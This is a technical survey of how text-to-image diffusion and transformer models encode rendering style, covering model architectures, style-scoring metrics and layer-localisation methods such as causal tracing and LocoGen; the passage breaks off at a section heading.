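# Locating and steering style in text-to-image diffusion and transformer models

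## How a text-to-image model turns the words for a style into an image

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces an image from a written description, called the prompt. In the prompt "a cat, stained glass", "cat" specifies the content, which is the objects and layout that the image depicts. "Stained glass" specifies the style, which is how the image renders that content, here as panes of saturated color separated by dark lead lines. The same cat could also be rendered as a photograph or a watercolor. The model learned to render stained glass from captioned images during training, and this ability is stored somewhere in its weights. Finding where requires understanding how the model turns words into pixels.

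Most of the models in which researchers have looked for style are latent diffusion models. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) described this design, and Stable Diffusion made it popular. A latent diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, working on a compressed version of the image.

### From the prompt to the finished picture

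First, the text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector of numbers called an embedding. Stable Diffusion 1 uses the text half of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on captioned images so that a caption and its picture get similar vectors. FLUX.1, which Black Forest Labs released in August 2024, uses both CLIP and T5, a Google language model trained only on text. In *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, Greenberg (2025) worked out from the public code that T5 gives FLUX.1 one vector per token, for up to 512 tokens, while CLIP gives it a single pooled vector for the whole prompt.

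A token's vector also depends on other tokens in the prompt. T5 processes the prompt in both directions, so its vector for "cat" can contain information about "stained glass". OpenAI's CLIP encoder processes the prompt from left to right. Because "cat" comes before "stained glass" here, only the vectors for "stained", "glass" and later tokens can contain information about the style. With either encoder, editing only the vectors for the two style words may therefore leave some of the style in other vectors.

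The picture begins as noise in a latent, a small grid of numbers that represents an image. An autoencoder, trained beforehand, has an encoder that compresses images into latents and a decoder that expands latents back into pixels. In FLUX.1, the latent has an eighth of the image's height and width, with 16 numbers at each position. The network groups each two-by-two block of positions into one image token, so a picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels becomes 64 × 64 = 4,096 image tokens, each covering 16 by 16 pixels.

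Next come the denoising steps. In training, the engineers mix the latent of a real image, $x_0$, with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, and the network learns to undo the mixture. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, mix the two along a straight line:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

At $t=0$ the latent is clean and at $t=1$ it is pure noise. The network takes $z_t$, the time $t$ and the prompt, and predicts the velocity $\epsilon - x_0$, which points from the image to the noise. Generation starts at $t=1$ and repeatedly evaluates the network and moves the latent a small step against the predicted velocity, until it reaches $t=0$. Earlier Stable Diffusion models mostly predict the noise $\epsilon$ itself, which serves the same purpose.

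The number of steps varies widely. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) gives 50 to 250 network evaluations as typical for a model of this kind, while FLUX.1 schnell, a version trained for speed, can produce an image with one. *SANA 1.5* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that pictures from SANA, an efficient model from NVIDIA and its partners, look finished after about 20 steps and that more steps do not repair early mistakes. In its example, objects misplaced at an early stage stayed where they were. Layout therefore seems to settle early. An experimenter can test whether the stained-glass style settles at the same time as the cat's position by intervening at some steps and not others.

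At each step many models run the network twice, once with the prompt and once without. This is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they replaced the conditioning information with an empty token at random, so that one network learned both jobs. In generation they combined the two predictions:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t, c) + w\,\big[\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing)\big]$$

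Here $c$ is the prompt, $\varnothing$ the empty token and $w$ the guidance strength. The bracket is the difference the prompt makes, which guidance amplifies. A larger $w$ gives images that match the prompt more closely and resemble one another more. Guidance is an imprecise way to strengthen a style, because the bracket contains everything the prompt changed, including both the cat and the stained glass. Batifol and colleagues also warn that guidance can over-saturate an image, which a careless viewer could mistake for a stained-glass style. FLUX.1 dev, the openly available version that most experiments can use at full quality, doesn't need the second run because its makers trained it to imitate a guided model, with the guidance strength as an additional input.

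After the last denoising step, the decoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass. It receives no text, so whatever makes the cat look like glass must already be in the latent. Researchers therefore look for style mainly in the text encoder and the denoising network. Some models have no separate decoder; *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes a family that denoises pixels directly.

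### How image positions read the prompt

Text enters the denoising network through attention layers. In the cross-attention layers of Rombach and colleagues, image positions supply the queries, and text tokens supply the keys and values:

$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t), \qquad K = W_K\,\tau(y), \qquad V = W_V\,\tau(y)$$

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

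Here $\varphi(z_t)$ is the network's activations at the image positions. An activation is the vector that a component produces for one position or token during one pass. $\tau(y)$ is the list of token embeddings for the prompt $y$, $d$ is the length of a key, and the three matrices $W$ are learned weights that differ from layer to layer. The dot product of a position's query with a token's key gives a score. Softmax turns the position's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the position receives the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors.

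In an invented example, one position on the cat's back has scores of 0, 1, 2 and 2 for "a", "cat", "stained" and "glass" after the division by $\sqrt{d}$. The weights are then about 0.05, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.40, so four fifths of this position's attention goes to the style words. How much those words change the image also depends on their value vectors, since a large weight on a short value vector adds little.

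Self-attention uses the same formula, but the keys and values, like the queries, come from the image positions, so every position can draw on every other. This lets the network join lead lines across the picture and spread one palette over the cat and the background. Once an early layer has made a region look like glass, self-attention can also pass that look to the rest of the image without the text, so cutting off the text afterwards may not remove it.

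### Three designs for the denoising network

The Stable Diffusion 1, 2 and XL models use a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the latent grid in its down blocks, processes the smallest version in a middle block and enlarges it again in its up blocks. Cross-attention layers at several of these levels bring in the text, and the words "stained glass" can act on the image at each of these layers. Podell, English and colleagues (2023) report in *SDXL* that the XL model's U-Net is three times the size of its predecessors', mainly because of additional attention blocks and a second text encoder. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) count 70 cross-attention layers in the XL model's U-Net in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*.

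A diffusion transformer, or DiT, replaces the convolutions with a stack of transformer blocks. Each image token has a vector, called the residual stream, to which every block adds its output. PixArt-α keeps cross-attention. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025) explain in *DiT-Air* that each PixArt-α block applies self-attention among image tokens, then cross-attention to the text, and that the text embeddings stay the same from the first block to the last. SANA uses the same design, but with a linear form of self-attention that takes less compute. Its 1.6-billion-parameter version has 20 blocks and its 4.8-billion-parameter version has 60.

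FLUX.1 takes its two-stream design from Stable Diffusion 3. Text tokens have their own residual stream and weights, and each double-stream block updates both the text and the image. In the block's joint attention operation, each stream computes its own queries, keys and values, the network concatenates the two sets, and every token attends to the whole sequence. *Seg4Diff* (2025) separates this operation into four kinds of attention: image to image, image to text, text to image and text to text. Cross-attention designs have no counterpart to the third kind, in which text tokens attend to image tokens. Because of this, the vectors for "stained glass" in the middle of FLUX.1 reflect the half-formed picture as well as the prompt. FLUX.1 has 19 double-stream blocks, followed by 38 single-stream blocks that process text and image tokens with one shared set of weights. At the end, the model discards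 the text tokens and decodes the image tokens. According to *TIDE* (2026), most leading models now use this kind of joint attention, including Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image.

Researchers disagree about whether the separate streams justify their extra parameters. Esser and colleagues argued that a fixed text representation is not ideal and reported better results with separate streams. Chen and colleagues at Apple objected that this comparison used a fairly small dataset and did not fully account for the extra parameters. They trained the competing designs on 1.5 billion image-text pairs. At the smallest size, a plain DiT, which runs text and image through the same weights, had considerably worse validation loss than the two-stream model, but the gap disappeared at the largest size. Dedicated text weights are therefore optional, and there is little reason to expect every good model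 to store its style knowledge in them.

The model's design determines how an experimenter can change the prompt inside it. In a U-Net or in PixArt-α, every cross-attention layer receives the same text embedding, so it is easy to give just one layer a different prompt. FLUX.1 has no fixed embedding to swap. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, run the model twice, once with the style in the prompt and once without, and copy the text stream of the second run into chosen blocks of the first. The prompt also affects the image through the pooled CLIP vector. *DifFRACT* (2026) explains that this vector and the time $t$ together determine scale, shift and gate values that adjust both the text and image streams in every double-stream block. An experimenter who replaces only the text tokens therefore leaves a style word such as "glass" encoded in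 the pooled vector.

Other models generate images token by token. An encoder turns an image into entries from a finite codebook, a transformer predicts those entries one after another as a language model predicts words, and a decoder turns the finished sequence into pixels. Two groups with competing methods have criticized this approach. Rombach and colleagues objected that it forces a two-dimensional image into an arbitrary one-dimensional order and needs strong compression and billions of parameters, and in 2025 Batifol and colleagues still complained of long running times in editing systems of this type. The main difference for the study of style is that these models have no noisy version of the whole image to intervene on, so methods that target a denoising step do not apply. Once the model has chosen a patch, that patch normally stays the same, and later patches take their style from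 the prompt and the earlier patches.

### Where a style could sit

"Where is stained glass in this model?" has several possible kinds of answer:

- In the text embedding, that is, in the vectors for the style words, in their neighbours, or in the pooled vector.
- In a layer or block. A few of the 70 cross-attention layers in SDXL might do most of the reading that matters for style.
- In an attention head. A layer computes attention several times in parallel with different matrices, and one of these heads might fetch the style words while others fetch the nouns.
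- In a neuron, a single number within an activation.
- In a direction, a fixed pattern across many neurons. The amount of stained glass would then be how far the activation extends along that pattern. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, are one means of finding such patterns.
- In a range of denoising steps.

These answers are compatible, since a direction belongs to a particular layer and may matter only at some steps. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) added directions to the activations of FLUX.1 schnell during only the first five of seven steps, because adding them at all seven left visible artifacts.

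### Responding, being needed and being sufficient

Suppose a researcher finds a neuron whose value is high whenever the model draws stained glass. The neuron might be responding to saturated colour or church windows rather than to the style itself, so this finding alone isn't enough to call it a stained-glass neuron.

To show that the model needs a component for a style, one has to remove the component's contribution and check that the style disappears while the cat stays. The cat has to stay because disabling a large part of the network can ruin the whole picture, which removes the stained-glass style too. Basu and colleagues use a gentler intervention. They give a few cross-attention layers a prompt that ends "in the style of painting" and all the other layers a prompt that names the artist. If the artist's style disappears from the image, those few layers were supplying it. Zarei and colleagues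 test both whether blocks respond to the style words and whether the model needs those blocks for the style. They rank blocks by how strongly the style words contribute to the image tokens there, which measures response, and then swap the prompt in the top-ranked blocks to see whether the style survives.

A component is sufficient for a style if changing it produces that style under a prompt that didn't ask for it. A component can respond clearly to a style and still fail this test. Shabalin and colleagues found a feature in FLUX.1, one direction from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, that was active on anime-style images. Adding it changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but had no effect for "A person". They suspect that steering works only when the prompt is already related to the feature. Their suspicion is based on a handful of features, mostly at one layer, but the result is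 enough to show that a claim of sufficiency should specify the prompts tested.

None of the three properties guarantees another. If two layers can each produce a stained-glass style, removing only one leaves the style intact, so neither is necessary, although each may be sufficient. A cross-attention layer can be necessary for the style and still not produce it from the prompt "a cat", because that prompt contains no style word.

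Which property matters depends on the goal. A user who wants to force a style needs components that are sufficient to produce it. Prompting is unreliable partly because the words are ambiguous. "Stained glass" is also an object, so a model can satisfy the prompt by drawing an ordinary cat in front of a stained-glass window. A developer who wants to remove an artist's style needs to find the components without which the model cannot draw it, and wants to leave everything else intact. To remove styles, Basu and colleagues edited the weights at the layers they had located. Zarei and colleagues report that retraining only the located blocks disturbed unrelated prompts less than retraining all of them. Someone who wants to understand the model will want evidence of all three properties.

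To locate a style, researchers first need pairs of prompts that differ only in style and a way to measure whether the style is present. They can then search for the relevant layers, blocks, attention heads, and single neurons and features. Once they find a feature, they check which images and prompts activate it, switch it off, and add its direction to images that lack the style. If a style is hard to describe in words, they can take the features from a reference image instead.

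## Prompt pairs and measures of style

Mistakes in the prompt pairs or the style score carry over into an experiment's results. For example, if stained-glass prompts produce more churches than the neutral prompts, a search for the layers that produce the style may instead find the layers that produce churches.

### Matching the prompts

The simplest prompt pair is "a cat, stained glass" and "a cat". A researcher generates both images from the same starting noise, because different noise alone would produce a different cat in a different pose. If the number of steps and the guidance strength are also the same, and the sampler adds no new noise along the way, any difference between the images comes from the prompts. Adding "stained glass" can also change the cat's position, because the words affect the image from the first step, while the layout is still forming.

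A single pair can't show whether a difference belongs to stained glass in general or only to stained-glass cats. The researcher therefore repeats the comparison with other subjects, such as a teapot, a bicycle and a harbor, and with several seeds, the numbers that fix the starting noise. Let $m$ be anything one can measure in a run, such as a style score or the value of a neuron. Its average change over $N$ subjects and $M$ seeds is

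$$\Delta = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big[m(\text{subject}_i\text{, stained glass};\ \text{seed}_j) - m(\text{subject}_i;\ \text{seed}_j)\Big]$$

Whatever varies from subject to subject tends to cancel in this average. Whatever stained glass brings with it every time remains.

Zarei and colleagues built a large set of such pairs using 1,108 artists from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of art. For each artist, they used 20 prompts to find the relevant blocks and 30 more to test them. The prompts described scenes such as a river in a forest or a horse-drawn carriage. They used "a painting" as the neutral stand-in for the artist.

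The choice of neutral counterpart determines what the comparison isolates:

| Counterpart of "a cat, stained glass" | What the difference contains |
|---|---|
| "a cat" | Everything that separates stained glass from the model's default image, which is probably a photograph. This includes whatever all artworks share. |
| "a painting of a cat" | What separates glass from paint: lead lines, flat panes and glowing color, but also the loss of brushwork. |
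| "a cat, mosaic" | A narrower contrast, because both images consist of colored pieces with lines between them. |
| "a cat beside a stained-glass window" | Mainly how the model draws the cat, because both prompts mention the glass. |

"A cat" is a suitable baseline prompt for turning the model's default image into stained glass. "A painting of a cat" is better for finding components specific to stained glass, because the comparison removes most of the components that respond to any artwork. Using both baselines and keeping only the components found in both comparisons is safer than relying on either one.

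Putting the style words last in both prompts of a pair, as in "A cat, oil painting", keeps CLIP's vector for "cat" identical across the pair. It also puts the words that differ in the same place, which makes it easier to swap activations token by token. In "A painting of a cat", the style word comes before "cat" and changes its vector.

### Windows, churches and lead lines

In a stained-glass image of a cat, the lead lines that cross the cat's body belong to the style, because they are part of how the image renders the cat. A church behind the cat or a window frame around it is content. In captioned photographs stained glass usually sits in a church window, so a model may well have learned to draw the lead lines, frame and church together. Averaging over subjects won't separate the style from this content, since the church can appear behind a teapot as easily as behind a cat.

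Artists' styles show the same problem. Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, gave SDXL Turbo, a fast version of SDXL, prompts that named two artists and no subject. Most of the images showed women, which the researchers attributed to what those artists usually painted. They also asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for women, houses and dogs in the styles of many artists, and searched a collection of real images for the closest match in style. The closest match was by the named artist for 10.8% of the images of women, 6.4% of those of houses and 4.9% of those of dogs. Few of the artists painted dogs. It isn't clear from these figures whether the model imitates a style less well on subjects the artist rarely painted or the measure relies partly on the subject.

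For stained glass, a researcher can add control prompts that mention stained-glass windows without asking for the style, such as "a photograph of a cat in a church with stained-glass windows". A component that responds as strongly to this photograph as to a cat in the style of stained glass is tracking windows. The subjects should include things that seldom appear in church windows, such as a bicycle. Cropping the image to the subject before scoring it also keeps a window in the background from raising the score.

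### CLIP scores and questions to vision-language models

The CLIP score is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for an image and its vector for a text such as "stained glass". Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The score takes little compute and works for any style with a name, but it also depends strongly on the image's content. When Somepalli and colleagues used CLIP to find the nearest match for a generated picture of a dog, it tended to return another dog in a different style. A photograph of a chapel could therefore get a higher score for "stained glass" than a picture of a cat made of glass panes.

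CLIP scores also change very little. Zarei and colleagues tried swapping the prompt in every group of six consecutive blocks of PixArt-α, and the most effective swap lowered the average CLIP score from 0.2255 to 0.2023. Whether that drop means the images lost much or little of the style depends on the score of images whose prompts never mentioned the style.

A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can answer a more precise question, such as "Is the cat itself made of stained glass?" The score is the share of images for which the model answers yes. Zarei and colleagues asked LLaVA, an open vision-language model, such questions, but considered both LLaVA and CLIP less reliable for styles than for other content.

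Accuracy at identifying styles depends heavily on the model. In *Does AI See like Art Historians?*, Limpijankit, Alshomary and colleagues (2026) had several models choose among five styles for real artworks, so guessing would be right a fifth of the time. On early modern art, OpenAI's GPT-5 was right 69% of the time, Alibaba's Qwen3 71%, and LLaVA-1.5 only 39%. LLaVA-1.5 gave one or two answers for nearly every work. On modern art, it correctly labelled 99% of the Abstract Expressionist works and 4% of the Cubist ones. A model with this habit could report stained glass in almost every image, so it should be asked the same question about the neutral images too. When the five styles were very different from one another, every model was right at least 78% of the time.

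The researchers also studied what these judgments are based on. They cut paintings into patches and broke down a model's activations into 128 recurring visual concepts, then showed six art historians on their team the patches that activated each concept most. The historians rated 93 of the 128 concepts at least moderately coherent, but gave only 60 one of the top two ratings. In a second test, the historians looked at 50 artworks along with the concepts the model associated most with them. They judged 22 of the 75 concepts (29%) irrelevant to the style the model had named, compared with more than 90% of concepts picked at random.

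A common type of mismatch between the model and the historians came from confusing content with style. For example, the model linked a concept made up of trees and forests to Romanticism much more strongly than the historians did. Counting a church as evidence of a stained-glass style would be the same mistake.

The historians agreed only moderately about the styles themselves, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Their average agreement with WikiArt's labels was similar, at 0.55. Labels for closely related historical styles are therefore an uncertain standard for any automatic score. People should find it easier to agree on whether a cat is made of glass panes than on whether a painting is Romantic or Realist.

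### Contrastive Style Descriptors

Somepalli and colleagues created Contrastive Style Descriptors, or CSD, to compare images by style instead of subject. They started from CLIP's image encoder and trained it further on 511,921 images whose captions contained one or more of 3,840 tags for artists, media and movements. The training pulled the vectors of two images together if they shared a tag and pushed them apart if they didn't. It also pulled together the vectors of flipped, rotated and resized copies of the same image. The researchers left out color changes and blurring, which are common in such training, because they would have taught the network to ignore style.

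CSD compares an image with another image, or with the average vector of many images in a style. To score how well an image matches the stained-glass style, a researcher needs reference images in that style. If every reference shows a church window, any remaining sensitivity to content will raise the scores of images that show churches, so the references should cover many subjects.

In a test of matching WikiArt paintings by artist, the nearest image was by the same artist 64.6% of the time for CSD and 59.4% for CLIP, compared with 0.09% by chance. Many errors were between artists of the same movement. For example, CSD confused Monet with Sisley and Picasso with Braque.

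These results show that CSD is good at ranking images. Whether a particular value, such as 0.6, means that the style is present is a different question. Somepalli and colleagues suggested that a similarity below 0.5 to an artist's average vector indicates that the style is absent, and one above 0.8 that it is present, but they offered this as a hypothesis after inspecting images for 96 artists. Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, tested such readings on 1,799 works by 91 artists. For each artist $k$, the test computes

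$$g_k = w_k - c_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the median similarity between two works by the artist, and $c_k$ is the median similarity between the artist's works and those of the most similar other artist. A negative gap means the artist's works are typically closer to that other artist's works than to one another.

The gap was negative for 23 of the 91 artists. The largest negative gap was for the Russian painter Mikhail Vrubel, whose works had a median similarity of 0.149 to one another and 0.247 to those of the American stained-glass designer Louis Comfort Tiffany. Many of the gaps are uncertain because there were few works per artist. Only two of the 23 stayed clearly below zero when Frochte resampled the works, and Vrubel's was not one of them.

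The overall level of similarity differs between artists, which is a more general problem. Pairs of works by Goya had a median similarity of 0.780, so a score of 0.4 would be low for an imitation of Goya and high for one of Vrubel. Comparing each image with an artist's whole set of works reduced the number of negative gaps to 15. A correction called CSLS, which lowers the scores of images that lie close to many others, reduced it further to 4.

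Frochte attributes the confusions to a training method that cannot mark two artists as belonging to the same tradition. This explanation depends on CSD having learned from WikiArt's artist labels, but Somepalli and colleagues describe tags that include movements. Training on a shared tag such as "impressionism" would teach CSD to represent different artists' work as more similar.

Experiments on a model's internals can avoid most of this difficulty by measuring change between two known points:

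$$\text{share of the style left} = \frac{s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{neutral}}}{s_{\text{style}} - s_{\text{neutral}}}$$

For example, if stained-glass images score 0.80 against the references, neutral images score 0.60, and the stained-glass images score 0.65 after an intervention, then a quarter of the original gap between stained-glass and neutral images remains (0.05 / 0.20). Zarei and colleagues reasoned similarly when they set their cutoff for a removed style at a level comparable to leaving the style out of the prompt.

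### UnlearnCanvas and trained classifiers

A classifier trained on labelled examples can label an image's style directly, for example as "mosaic" or "watercolor". Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *UnlearnCanvas*, built a dataset that can train such a classifier, though they made it mainly to test methods that make a model forget a concept. They collected 20 photographs of each of 20 kinds of object and used Fotor, a commercial photo editor, to convert every photograph into 60 styles. Since each photograph appears in every style, a classifier can't learn that one style usually comes with churches and another with dogs.

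The dataset's "Van Gogh" style is Fotor's filter rather than Van Gogh's own painting. Some of the other styles, such as Winter and Blossom Season, also describe subjects, so a model could satisfy a Winter prompt by adding snow rather than changing the style. The 50 styles that Zhang and colleagues used in their experiments don't include stained glass; the nearest are Mosaic and Byzantine.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these images and trained a classifier on the same dataset. The classifier labelled the styles of the generator's images with 98% accuracy, which is close to a best case because both models had learned the styles from the same source. A classifier they trained on WikiArt did worse under similar conditions. Its accuracy was 85.4% on real paintings but 56.7% on images from a version of Stable Diffusion 2 that they had fine-tuned on WikiArt.

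The gap can be far larger for a generator that never saw the classifier's training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, a September 2026 study of sparse autoencoders in diffusion transformers, applied the released UnlearnCanvas classifier to images from SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, two models that need only one or two steps. Its first choice was right for just 9.9% and 9.5% of the images. The researchers then trained a new evaluator for each generator, covering 50 styles and plain images:

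| Evaluator and test images | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt |
|---|---|---|
| Released classifier, external images | 9.9% | 9.5% |
| Evaluator trained for the other generator, external images | 51.1% | 52.6% |
| Evaluator trained for this generator, external images | 77.5% | 66.7% |
| Evaluator trained for this generator, validation images | 60.2% | 51.7% |

Results are considerably lower on the validation images than on the external set, so 77.5% and 66.7% are not reliable estimates for new prompts. Even an evaluator trained for one of the two fast diffusion transformers lost much of its accuracy on the other. Xu and colleagues therefore kept only styles that the new evaluators recognized at least 80% of the time on both sets of images and for both generators. Ten of the 50 styles passed, including Mosaic, Watercolor, Pencil Drawing and Van Gogh. The researchers chose them before looking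 at any intervention results, so they could not favor styles that made their method look good.

The 9.9% doesn't show how much of the failure was due to the classifier. SANA-Sprint may not have learned which styles Fotor's names "Superstring" and "Warm Smear" refer to, in which case no classifier should find those styles in its images. Retraining the classifier doesn't fully solve this. If the labels come from the prompts, it can learn to recognize whatever the generator draws for "Superstring", whether or not the image resembles the intended style. Even for the ten reliable styles, Xu and colleagues caution that suppressing a style feature could change an image's label but leave traces of the old style.

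### Scoring the content too

An intervention can get a high style score even if it ruins the image. Zhang and colleagues found that two methods for removing styles, ESD and UCE, each succeeded in about 98% of cases. An object classifier still recognized 94% of the objects in other images after ESD, but only 48% after UCE.

An object classifier is a sensible content score if the cat is allowed to move, since it confirms that there is a cat but not that it is the same cat in the same pose. To check the layout, *ArtNVG* (2024), a paper on stylizing 3D scenes, uses content feature structural distance. This measures how similar each position in an image is to every other position, then compares the results for the original and stylized images. Two ears that matched in the original should still match after both have turned into blue glass. According to the paper, LPIPS, a common measure of visual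 difference between images, may be affected by the style itself. The lead lines in stained glass could still raise the structural distance, because they divide areas that used to be uniform.

### A checklist for style experiments

- Hold out subjects. Use some subjects to find a component and different ones to test it, including a few that rarely appear in the chosen style.
- Use several seeds, and the same ones in every condition. For each style Xu and colleagues generated eight kinds of object from five seeds, 40 images in all. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error for 40 independent images is about 8 percentage points, so small differences between methods mean little.
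- Test the score on unmodified images before intervening. It should separate stained-glass images from neutral ones, and from photographs that merely contain a stained-glass window. The model that supplies the score should not be the one that helped choose the component.
- Report a content score beside every style score, on the same images.
- Have people check a sample without knowing which images come from the intervention, and report how often they agree. In a test by Somepalli and colleagues, 30 untrained people were worse than most automatic methods at matching works by the same artist. A concrete question, such as whether lead lines divide the cat's body, is likely to work better than asking whether two images share a style.

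## Finding the layers that control style by swapping prompts and activations

With matched prompts and a tested style score, a researcher can look for the layers that produce a style. The usual experiment compares two runs of the model, one with "stained glass" in the prompt and one without. Activation patching copies a chosen layer's activations from one run into the other, while prompt swapping replaces only the text that the layer receives. Most of the early results come from U-Nets, where the two techniques led to quite different conclusions.

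### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a kind of activation patching that researchers first used to find where language models store facts. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted it to Stable Diffusion. Their method takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model draws a prompt such as "a bicycle in the style of Van Gogh", and the researcher saves the activations.
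2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds Gaussian noise to the word embedding of "Van Gogh", and the image no longer follows that part of the prompt.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher overwrites one layer's activations with those from the clean run at every denoising step.

If the style comes back, the layer counts as causal. For stained glass, the noise would go on "stained glass". The size of the effect for layer $i$ is

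$$E_i = \big|\,\mathrm{CLIP}(x_i, c) - \mathrm{CLIP}(x_{\text{corr}}, c)\,\big|$$

where $x_i$ is the image with layer $i$ restored, $x_{\text{corr}}$ is the corrupted image and $c$ is the original caption. To set a cutoff, the researchers asked people whether the restored images matched their captions, using ten prompts for each visual attribute. The main test of style used 560 captions, which combined 80 everyday objects with six artists' names and the word "baroque". Since $c$ is the whole caption, a layer can also raise its score by improving the bicycle.

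Causal layers were spread across almost all of the U-Net, with more in the up-blocks than in the down or middle blocks. The first self-attention layer was causal for style but not for objects, colors or actions. Most of the cross-attention layers, which condition the image on the prompt, were not causal, though one in the middle block was causal for actions.

The result was much simpler in Stable Diffusion's CLIP text encoder, where Basu, Zhao and colleagues found a single causal state for all the attributes they traced. It was the output of the first self-attention layer at the last token of the corrupted phrase ("glass" in "stained glass"). To check this, they changed one matrix in that layer so that the encoder would treat one caption as another. This removed the unwanted style or object, while the same edit in any of the 11 later self-attention layers had little effect.

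This layer may matter partly because of its position. It comes directly after the noisy word embedding, so restoring it corrects the noise early. One layer later, the tokens that follow "glass" have already used the noisy version, and restoring a single token no longer corrects them.

The result did not carry over to SDXL. Using causal tracing, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) reported finding no single text-encoder state in that model that could restore an attribute. One possible explanation is that SDXL has two text encoders, so repairing one may leave too much damage in the other. A researcher who wants to edit stained glass in SDXL therefore can't assume that the first self-attention layer is the right place.

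### Seeing what a text-encoder layer contains

Causal tracing tests whether a layer can bring a style back, but it doesn't show what the prompt looks like at that layer. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, found a simple way to see this. They stop the text encoder early and have the diffusion model draw whatever it has produced so far:

$$I_\ell = \mathrm{Diff}\big(\mathrm{LN}(h^\ell)\big)$$

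Here $h^\ell$ is the set of token vectors after layer $\ell$, including the padding tokens, and $\mathrm{LN}$ is the encoder's final normalization. Without that normalization the images are incoherent. The method needs no extra training.

The researchers applied it to Stable Diffusion 2.1 and to DeepFloyd IF, an open U-Net model that encodes prompts with T5. They generated an image from every fourth layer, with four seeds per prompt, and collected answers to about 66,560 questions about the images. People gave most of the answers, and GPT-4V, an OpenAI vision-language model, gave 37%.

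In DeepFloyd, simple objects appeared between layers 4 and 16, objects with a color between layers 16 and 20, and pairs of colored objects only around layers 20 to 24. Early layers often produced the right objects in the wrong relation. For "a cake on a cloud", one early layer produced a cake decorated with a cloud, a later one produced clouds as frosting, and only the last layer produced a cake on a cloud. Unusual animals emerged less gradually in Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder than in T5, and CLIP's first meaningful picture already looked much like the final one.

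Toker and colleagues found that in about 80% of the failures on simpler prompts, involving colored objects and spatial relations, some earlier layer had a correct image. They did not test rendering styles, but "A cat, stained glass" poses a similar problem because the encoder has to attach the glass to the cat instead of placing a window beside it. If the final image shows an ordinary cat in front of a window, the lens can show whether an earlier layer produced a stained-glass cat.

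A blank or confused image from an early layer is harder to interpret. The diffusion model was trained to use only the encoder's final output, so the style may already be present in a form it can't use. For the same reason, the lens can show a concept forming over many layers while causal tracing finds one early causal state. These results don't contradict each other, because an early layer can carry information the model needs long before the diffusion model can turn that information into an image.

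### LocoGen's search through the cross-attention layers

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues responded to the failure on SDXL with a different search, called LocoGen. It leaves the text encoder alone and changes the prompt that a few cross-attention layers in the U-Net receive. For stained glass it would go as follows:

1. Encode a style prompt, "a cat, stained glass", and a neutral prompt, "a cat".
2. Choose a window of $m$ adjacent cross-attention layers. Give these layers the neutral embedding and all the others the style embedding.
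3. Generate an image and compute its CLIP score for the style words.
4. Move the window along by one layer and repeat until it has covered the whole U-Net.
5. Average the scores over prompts and seeds. The window with the lowest average is where the style words matter most.

If $x_j$ is the image with the neutral prompt in layers $j$ to $j+m-1$, the search looks for

$$\hat{\jmath} = \arg\min_j\ \overline{\mathrm{CLIP}}(x_j,\ \text{"stained glass"})$$

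where the bar denotes the average. Inside the window, the keys and values come from "a cat". The queries still come from the image, so these layers continue to work on a picture that the other layers are turning into glass.

Some window always has the lowest score, even if none matters much, so the researcher should also calculate what share of the style remains after the swap in that window. If most of it remains, other layers also control the style.

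The original study used the neutral prompt "a painting" for artists' styles. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, style was most sensitive at layer 8 with $m=2$. In SDXL, style was most sensitive at layer 45 with $m=3$, and objects at layer 15. Human evaluators confirmed the located layers in 92.58% of cases, which is good evidence that swapping the prompt there visibly changes the intended attribute, but weaker evidence of how much the neighboring layers matter.

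Examples in the study's appendix also show that a layer found this way can control more than style. In SDXL, giving layer 45 a different prompt removed Van Gogh's style from a house, but a swap at the same layer also changed who appeared for "President of the United States". In the examples from OpenJourney, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, layer 8 controlled the styles of Van Gogh and Monet, while layer 6 controlled facts and the cartoon dog Snoopy. A researcher looking for the layers that control stained glass should therefore run the same swap on prompts that change the cat, and see whether the lowest score falls in the same window.

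DeepFloyd had no single location for style. Images changed most at layer 12 for prompts naming Van Gogh and at layer 16 for prompts naming Monet. The locations of facts also varied, with the American president at layer 12 and the British monarch at layer 6. Since even near contemporaries like Van Gogh and Monet can have different locations, averaging over many artists could select a window of layers that is best for none of them. There is little reason to expect a search on Van Gogh to find the right layers for stained glass, which differs from his work far more than Monet's does.

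### Why restoring and replacing can disagree

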